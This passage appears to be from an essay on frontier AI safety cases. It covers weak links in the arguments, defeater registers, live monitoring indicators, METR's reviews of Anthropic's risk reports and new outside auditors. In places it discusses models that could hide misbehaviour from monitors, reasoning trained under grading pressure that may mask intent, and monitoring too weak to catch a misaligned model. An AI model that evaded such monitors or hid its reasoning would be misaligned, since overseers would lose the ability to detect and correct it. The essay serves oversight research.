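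The links are unlikely to be equally strong. After the CrowdStrike example, a reader might give the claim that severe harm requires great stealth a 30% chance of being false. If the other eleven links each have a 2% chance of failing and failures are independent, the chance that at least one link fails rises to 44%. Halving the chance of failure for each of those eleven links would reduce the total only to 37%, while bringing the weak link down to 2% would reduce it to 21.5%. The team should therefore work on the weakest link first.

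A second line of argument can reduce the doubt. The Gemini case has one because the model needs to lack only one of the two abilities. If each inability claim had a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, there would be a 4% chance that both were wrong. But poor prompting could lower the scores on both sets of tasks. If there were a 10% chance of that, the chance that both claims are wrong could not be much below 10%.

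Many claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also share a dependency. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, and the first is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Several later claims rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. That evidence is weak if a model can hide what it does, so an error in the first claim would also weaken those later claims.

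The report mostly uses words such as "likely" instead of percentages, which makes it hard to combine the likelihoods of several steps. One of its claims is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain threats inside the company. That claim depends on four steps: a misaligned model would make several attempts, many would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. Anthropic considers each step likely. If "likely" meant 95%, all four would happen 81% of the time, but if it meant 80%, they would happen only 41% of the time.

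Using numbers instead is open to good objections. The 2% would have to come from expert opinion, because nobody has a record of thousands of similar safety cases from which to calculate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questions survey evidence in an earlier Anthropic report, partly because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get.

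The total also leaves out any unlisted dependencies. A careful team that finds 20 links will report more doubt than a careless team that finds five, even if their systems are equally safe.

Two of the Gemini reviewers tried a formal method of weighing the evidence. For each claim, they considered whether the test results were more probable if the claim was true than if it was false. They found the exercise valuable because it made them consider the evidence in different ways, but they could not use its results directly. A team can similarly use rough figures to find the weakest link or to see that its conclusion is too confident, but such figures are much less suitable as a threshold for approving a model.

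### Registers of defeaters

A team can list doubts in what is called a defeater register and deal with each one, rather than adding them up. The Gemini reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims for a case with no remaining credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, drew on 46 papers to work out what each entry should contain. They arrived at 16 criteria and arranged them under six questions: who, what, when, where, why and how. A simplified entry for the doubt about prompting in the Gemini case might look like this:

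| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| What | Better prompts might raise the stealth score above the pass mark |
| Who | An outside reviewer with experience of testing language models |
| When | During the review of the first release |
| Where | The link from the stealth scores to the inability claim |
| Why it matters | One of the two inability claims would fail |
| How the team will respond | A second team will spend two weeks trying to raise the score |
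| Remaining risk | A longer effort might succeed |
| Check again if | The model or its tools change, or someone publishes a better prompting method |
| Status | Open |

Such an entry helps with impact analysis because it lists the changes that should reopen the question. It also preserves the reasoning if the person who raised the doubt leaves.

Closing an entry rarely removes all doubt. If a team closes twelve entries and each leaves a 2% chance of error, the register will have no open defeaters, but the total doubt could still be as high as 24%. Somebody therefore has to review the remaining risks together.

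*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes another register, for things that the person approving a system does not understand. It also treats unease as a reason to look for defeaters. OpenAI's expert testers felt such unease about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robot manufacturer that wants a frontier model to write code for its products. They found that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which frontier developers do not currently provide. The customer can record its doubts about the model's training or safeguards but may have no way to resolve them.

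There is little evidence yet that registers prevent failures. Gohar and colleagues applied their cards to two case studies and left wider user trials for future work.

### Safety cases tied to live measurements

A register may tell a team to recheck a claim after a certain change, but somebody still has to notice the change. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, in which software helps with this by tying claims to indicators that the developer monitors. For a claim about a safeguard, it could work as follows:

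1. The developer claims that a filter checks at least 99.9% of requests to the model.
2. Software measures the share of requests that the filter actually checks.
3. If the share falls below 99.9%, the software marks the claim, and every claim that relies on it, as in doubt.
4. People decide whether to repair the filter, restrict the model or withdraw the claim.

An indicator like this might have helped Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers, a program that screens for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk.

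The indicator would have to compare the requests that reached the filter with all the requests that reached the model. If it counted only the filter's traffic, it could show 100% while other requests bypassed the filter.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also links claims to live measurements and explains why AI safety cases are hard to keep up to date. A model's behaviour can change qualitatively as it gets larger or when its prompts change, and developers often discover new abilities only after training. An indicator that worked well for a small model may therefore measure the wrong thing in a larger one.

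Some systems also lack a reliable standard for comparison. Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system that helps evaluate tenders, which are companies' bids for public contracts. In cases like this, developers often argue that the AI is no worse than the existing process, although nobody certified that process. If the human assessors favour large companies, an AI that agrees with them will score well and repeat their bias.

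The government department may also rely on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. If an indicator then changed suddenly, the department would know that something had happened but might be unable to find out what.

Adding more indicators produces more false alarms. Suppose a safety case has 50 claims with four indicators each, and each indicator has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. Staff would face an average of two false alarms a day, or about 730 a year, and might start to dismiss alarms. Looser limits would cause fewer false alarms but could delay a real warning.

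Monitoring also covers only what someone decided to measure. Gohar and colleagues point out that such systems need triggers chosen in advance and do not handle changes in context.

### Whether these cases neglect development

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the more basic criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on tests of the finished model and pay too little attention to how the developer made it. They say an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced the dangers throughout its development, and trials such as bird-strike tests are only part of the argument for its safety.

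In their view, a safety case should begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. For instance, if a hazard analysis shows that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could change the training data. A developer that waits for the final tests has fewer options.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise one template for giving no argument that connects its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Kelly found a similar fault in older safety cases. The review of the Gemini case supports the criticism. Google DeepMind published no hazard analysis with the case and no assessment of how rigorous the evidence needed to be.

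Company risk reports have begun to cover development. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has sections on training environments, monitoring of training data and contamination risk. In its August report, Anthropic claims that its training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment.

The August report also contains unfavourable evidence about development. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger thezvi, covers direct training on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The criticism by Feakins and colleagues therefore fits the research templates they examined better than it fits Anthropic's 2026 reports.

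The comparison with engines also has limits. An engineer can explain how a stronger fan blade makes damage from a bird strike less likely, but a developer cannot explain a model's behaviour from its training records in the same way. Good development records therefore cannot replace tests of the finished model.

They can, however, show when a test result deserves less trust. The August report, by thezvi's account, also discloses that Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that scores well. If testers later find nothing suspicious in its reasoning, that is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, but only someone who has seen the training record will know this.

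Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover more, but Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that writing one is useful at all. They report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

In principle, a safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development, but a company that wants to release a model may still write one to support a decision it has already made. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons for outside review.

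### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has published several risk reports that METR reviewed. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released it with an internal review and one by METR.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think that the report adequately supported this conclusion. The argument also covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

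In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

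METR therefore accepted the conclusion but did not accept that the evidence justified much confidence in it. Its agreement may also be short-lived, because it depends on limits that Anthropic is working to overcome.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and the monitoring supports the claim that staff would catch a misaligned model in time.

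METR's review was relatively lightweight, and METR saw only the report, not the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report's readers did not. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that it had found redacted evidence important, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about how that evidence supports the report's claims.

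METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A safety case that relied on the models being below the threshold would need revision despite this agreement about overall risk.

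### Who checks the cases

Outside checks on frontier safety cases depend largely on the companies' cooperation. Independent researchers can examine what a company publishes, as the Gemini reviewers did, but those reviewers had only limited contact with Google DeepMind. METR sees more because companies choose to give it access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

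In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, which could fill part of the gap that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be an effective check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR's critical reviews partly answer the doubt about independence, because they show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. They do not answer the point about authority, because METR cannot stop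 a release.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to each hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

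Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor had examined any safety claims.

How much the auditors find will depend on the documents and access they have. The Gemini reviewers recommend giving a reviewer the hazard analysis, a definition of the harm, a description of the complete system and its users, and the period for which the case is valid. With those documents, an auditor could settle most entries marked "unknown" in the Gemini table. To check the assumptions about prompting and monitoring, the auditor would also need access to the model and to records of what the monitoring had missed.
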